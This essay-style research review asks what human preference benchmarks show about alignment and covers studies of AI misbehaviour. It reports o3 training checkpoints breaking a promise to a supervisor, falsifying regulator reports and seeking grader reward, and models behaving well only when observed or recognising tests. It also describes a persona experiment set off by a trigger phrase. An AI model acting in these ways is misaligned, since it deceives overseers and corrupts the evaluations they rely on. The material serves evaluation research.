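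They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
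|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version looks more honest than the early one in the right-hand column but much less honest in the left-hand column. A tester who examined only cases where the models expected to benefit from honesty would have wrongly ranked the late version as more honest in every other situation, and more tests of the same kind would have reinforced that error.

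The pattern also appeared in a test where the model could falsify reports to regulators, and in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the late version followed the grader's supposed style preferences more than the early version did. When the documents put two other parties in conflict, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to documents in general.

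Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but a model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of four tests. They also had to adjust the documents repeatedly to get reliable results, so a finding of no reward-seeking could simply mean that the documents hadn't worked. The o3 evidence comes from one training run, and safety training might have changed the result.

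The graders in that run were automated, and the study did not compare fine-tuning methods. It is relevant to preference benchmarks because a judge's approval can become a target in the same way as a grader's score. DPO trains without a reward model, so it might encourage reward-seeking less than PPO does, but this is speculation. The small GPT-J models in Rafailov and colleagues' study were probably too weak to reason about graders. They also only wrote summaries, which gave them no opportunity to act differently when unobserved.

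### What preference evidence is good for

Preference results are still some evidence about alignment, because a model that people find unhelpful fails at part of alignment. A method that can't train a model to summarise a Reddit post the way people want is unlikely to work when the instructions are harder to follow and the results are harder to check.

Suppose that of 100 training runs, 60 produce models that always behave well, 30 produce models with obvious faults, and 10 produce models that behave well only when observed. A preference test that screens out all 30 obviously faulty models raises the share of good models from 60% to 86% among those that remain. But it also raises the share that behave well only when observed, from 10% to 14%.

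A good model can also lose a preference test, for example because it is too candid for judges who like flattery. The argument from failure on easy tasks applies only to methods that do badly. PPO's summaries won 42% of the votes against DPO's, which is far from a failure to produce useful summaries.

InstructGPT is more positive evidence because training on preferences also improved some qualities that Ouyang and colleagues measured separately. In tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT models invented details 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Truthfulness on TruthfulQA improved at every model size except the smallest. InstructGPT could also follow some instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although both were rare in its fine-tuning data. Ouyang and colleagues didn't measure these abilities systematically, and the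 model often replied in English to prompts in another language.

Harmlessness improved less consistently. When the models were told to use respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when the models were told to use toxic language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. It had become better at doing what the user asked, which is the first of the three meanings of alignment and can conflict with harmlessness. On tests of social bias, InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3.

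Askell and colleagues argue that researchers should first establish an aligned baseline with current assistants, though they accept that aligning extremely capable AI may be qualitatively different. Researchers who succeed can then try to break their methods and study how well they hold up as models improve, while those who keep failing learn which problems are hardest. Ouyang and colleagues also value the quick feedback on what works, but they acknowledge that this approach doesn't address problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

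This is a good argument for using simple tasks to develop methods. But researchers can only learn how to fix a problem in a test setting where it can occur. A summariser without tools can't exceed its authority, so work on summaries can't show whether a method discourages that.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports promising results from RLHF but raises the concern that the techniques might align models only "on the surface", leaving harmful tendencies that appear in subtler situations. The later results on agentic tests fit that concern.

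### Are preferences the right target?

Some philosophers argue that preferences are the wrong thing to align a system with, even if a test measures them accurately.

Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets for alignment: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Gabriel raises three objections to revealed preferences, which are those a person's choices show. People sometimes prefer things that harm them, as in addiction. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. And people who have had few opportunities may learn to want less than they deserve. Better information would correct some mistakes, but a fully informed person can still want to hurt someone. Observed choices also provide little guidance about rare situations such as emergencies, where good behaviour may matter most.

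*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for robust alignment. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form their preferences partly through using AI. A system can satisfy people by serving what they already want or by changing what they want, and a test of expressed preferences can't distinguish the two.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make an objection that applies more closely to benchmarks. A judge comparing answers is usually assessing how good each one is as an answer of a certain kind, not expressing a personal desire, much as someone can call a knife good without wanting one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that models of such judgements can guide behaviour in the same context but are unlikely to generalise beyond it.

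They also point out that people may find two options incomparable, for example when one career offers security and another offers creative freedom. A judge who finds two pieces of career advice incomparable has to pick one or call a tie, which normally means that the two are equally good. On such questions, a good assistant might help the user think and leave the choice open, yet judges may prefer an answer that confidently recommends a career.

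Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning assistants with standards that suit their role and that the people affected negotiate and agree on. By these standards, a good assistant would respect a user's values even when they conflict with an immediate request, and would refuse to help harm others.

One reply is that votes can serve this aim too. If judges apply a standard such as helpfulness or truthfulness, their votes are data about what meets that standard, whatever the judges personally want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this and think existing preference methods already partly work this way. They also accept scoring by a single number for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another, such as planning a trip. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) offers a more technical reply, arguing that reward functions can encode any desired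 behaviour, even if they are not always the best way to represent norms.

The first reply is convincing, but it narrows what a vote can show. DPO's 58%, for example, is evidence only about how well summaries cover a post's main points. Evidence about the standards of a good assistant would have to come from judges who applied them to situations where they matter. The technical reply doesn't remove this need, because even if some reward function can represent the right behaviour in an emergency, votes on Reddit summaries can't identify it.

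### Tests for what votes leave out

Researchers can test several of the missing qualities directly. Each test below addresses a question that a count of preferred answers leaves open.

| Question | More direct test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Are the model's statements true? | Questions with known answers, and checks for details missing from the source | Doesn't show whether the model states what it internally treats as true |
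| Did fine-tuning affect unrelated behaviour? | Questions on many subjects, asked both normally and in the style of the training data | Testers may not know which training data caused a problem |
| Does the model stay within its authority? | Tasks with simulated tools, scored by what the model does | The model may behave differently with real tools |
| Does good behaviour depend on expected rewards? | The paired documents of Højmark and colleagues | A negative result may mean that the documents failed |
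| Has training changed the model in ways its answers don't yet show? | Measurements of activity inside the network | Researchers must already know what to look for |

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. One feature, which they interpreted as a "toxic persona", was active in every model with emergent misalignment they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. In some cases, they could use the feature to detect a problem before any misaligned answers appeared in their tests. But they found it by studying models they already knew to be misaligned, and a different kind of misalignment might involve different features.

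A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues show a model reasoning that it should side with users because graders would reward it for doing so. Tests of action and honesty can therefore have the same problem as votes, if a model behaves well because it expects someone to check. Paired documents reduce this risk because the test prompt doesn't mention what the grader supposedly wants, but Højmark and colleagues doubt that the method will keep working on models that can notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

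These tests can be run without human votes, and researchers could run most of them on the same models they had trained for a preference comparison. To draw conclusions about the methods, they would need several training runs of each. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1, changing only the random seed. They used data that included 90 answers matching details of Hitler's life, with an instruction intended to stop the model from adopting that identity elsewhere. The instruction worked for nine of the ten under normal conditions. When the researchers told those nine "When roleplaying, be funny!" and asked their name, some never answered "Hitler" and others did up to 90% of the time.
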